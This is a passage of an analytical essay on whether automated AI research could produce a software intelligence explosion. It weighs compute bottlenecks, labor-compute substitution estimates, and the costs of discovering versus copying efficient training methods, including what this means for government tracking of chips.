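They use 1 for the first number, because efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3× a year. They use 6.5 for the last, meaning that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle number must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

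Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. This is below the threshold, and the true gain is probably smaller because the fourfold estimate is probably too high.

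The comparison between 9% and 15% assumes that efficiency improves 3× a year. If it improves 10× a year while research inputs still grow 3×, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below 9%. But METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4× to 2×, or 2% to 4% per point. Productivity figures also measure how much people get done, and research effort rises by less than that if experiments limit it. So the loop probably isn't sustaining itself yet, but the margin is much less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

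In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training. They found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending on the agents and their experiments. For comparison, human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents' results come from a single attempt, so a better setup might get further.

Experiment compute isn't the only kind that can run short. Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping until *training* compute catches up:

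C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, all in arbitrary units. Suppose T is 10. Improving A from 1 to 10 raises C from 10 to 100, but improving A further to 1,000 leaves C at 100, because the further improvements only help in training runs larger than anyone can carry out. If T then doubles to 20, C rises to 400.

In this example, a million AI researchers could make excellent discoveries but be unable to use them until they had more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that real researchers might respond by looking for different algorithms. Past methods may favor large runs because developers expected their runs to keep growing. If their compute were fixed, developers would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as academic groups already do.

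A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to look for efficient methods, and there is some evidence that this helps. DeepSeek developed several such methods with far fewer chips than its American competitors. But a shortage also gives researchers fewer chances to test those methods. Most of the major advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out.

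### Doing more with the same chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck. One is that researchers can run smaller experiments. A company with 10^27 FLOP a year for experiments can run 1,000 of 10^24 FLOP, or 100,000 of 10^22 FLOP if its researchers learn to predict large-scale results from the smaller ones. Better algorithms also help, since doubling their efficiency allows twice as many experiments at the same level of capability.

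Needing less compute to reach a given capability doesn't help research if experiments must stay close to the size of the largest training runs. Davidson replies that the world has enough compute for fewer such experiments than it did ten years ago, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. Progress should have slowed if these experiments were essential, but it didn't.

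Josephson thinks this overlooks how much bigger "small" experiments have become. A hundred H100s can do about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in a week, at which rate they could repeat GPT-3's training in about three months. A leading company can use that many chips for a minor test. Both may be right, since researchers may need tests that grow with the models but not tests at full size. With a fixed set of chips, that would slow an intelligence explosion more than Whitfill and Wu's first estimate implies, but less than their second.

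Researchers can also choose experiments better, design tests that settle several questions at once, and stop bad runs early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times. Estimates of σ from other industries don't capture this because they measure what happens when a company hires more workers rather than smarter ones.

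Those estimates of σ range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the gain from unlimited AI labor to between 2× and 100×. They come from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automating AI research could change it by a factor of many thousands. Davidson thinks a limit below 10× is implausible and puts σ between 0.83 and 1. A hundred times more labor makes research 6 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 10 times as fast if σ is 1. With 100,000 times more labor, research is 20 times as fast at 0.83 and more than 300 times as fast at 1. If σ is in Davidson's range, a shortage of compute would do little to prevent an explosion from starting but could end it early.

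Some improvements may need fewer large experiments. AI systems could write new problems for reinforcement learning, along with programs that check the answers. Developers would still have to train on the problems to find out whether they help, but they could start from an existing model instead of pretraining a new one. Cunningham and colleagues think this work is relatively easy to automate, and that better filtering of pretraining text is more of a one-time gain. Davidson argues that one good route to improvement is enough, so a bottleneck would have to block all of them.

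He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute increases 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Ho's 15% estimate for a similar jump falls within this range, even though he expects strong bottlenecks. Tadepalli's simulations produce an intelligence explosion 49% of the time, but they don't help settle how much compute the research needs, because the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out bottlenecks in both experiment and training compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) fairly describes the evidence on compute as mixed.

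Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that new experiments are the best way to make progress. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could begin by asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

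### Discovering a method and copying it

Someone who obtains a finished method doesn't have to pay for the research that produced it. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The training run then costs about $19 million at October 2026 compute rental prices. If the discoverer divided its spending as OpenAI did in 2024, it would have spent roughly another $180 million on experiments and other research. That money pays for many discoveries, so only part of it counts as the cost of this method, but someone who copies the method avoids most of that spending.

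Developers have often reproduced each other's AI advances quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, though DeepMind had published limited information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

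But copiers still have to experiment. If copying removed most of the need for research, Z.ai and MiniMax should spend a much larger share on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share is about twice as large, but much of that comes from one uncertain estimate, and Z.ai's is nearly the same as OpenAI's. Both companies are also trying to build competitive new products, so a group that only wants to reproduce one existing model can probably manage with less research.

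Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for having a tenth of the leading developers' compute, because the leaders also copy from others and keep improving while a follower trains. This matters for competition at the frontier, but it offers little reassurance to a government worried about one dangerous capability, since a group that wants only that capability doesn't need to keep up with the leaders.

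The first developer of an efficient method may therefore be easy to detect even if its final training run isn't. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, yet Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At $2.74 per chip-hour, that budget would rent about two million H100s for the year. Much of that capacity serves customers, but a government that tracks chips would know which companies could carry out a large search for such methods.

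Chip records offer much less protection once others learn the method. Sharing a method doesn't require a data center, and the next developer needs only enough chips for the final run and some trial runs.

The value of σ also affects whether a small group could find such a method without help. The 290 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP could instead run about 4,500 copies of a model with a trillion weights. If those copies could replace most experiments with careful reasoning, the same chips might be enough to discover efficient methods as well as use them. But if labor and experiments are strong complements, most of the copies would be idle until experiments finished, and the group would have to get its methods from someone with far more compute.
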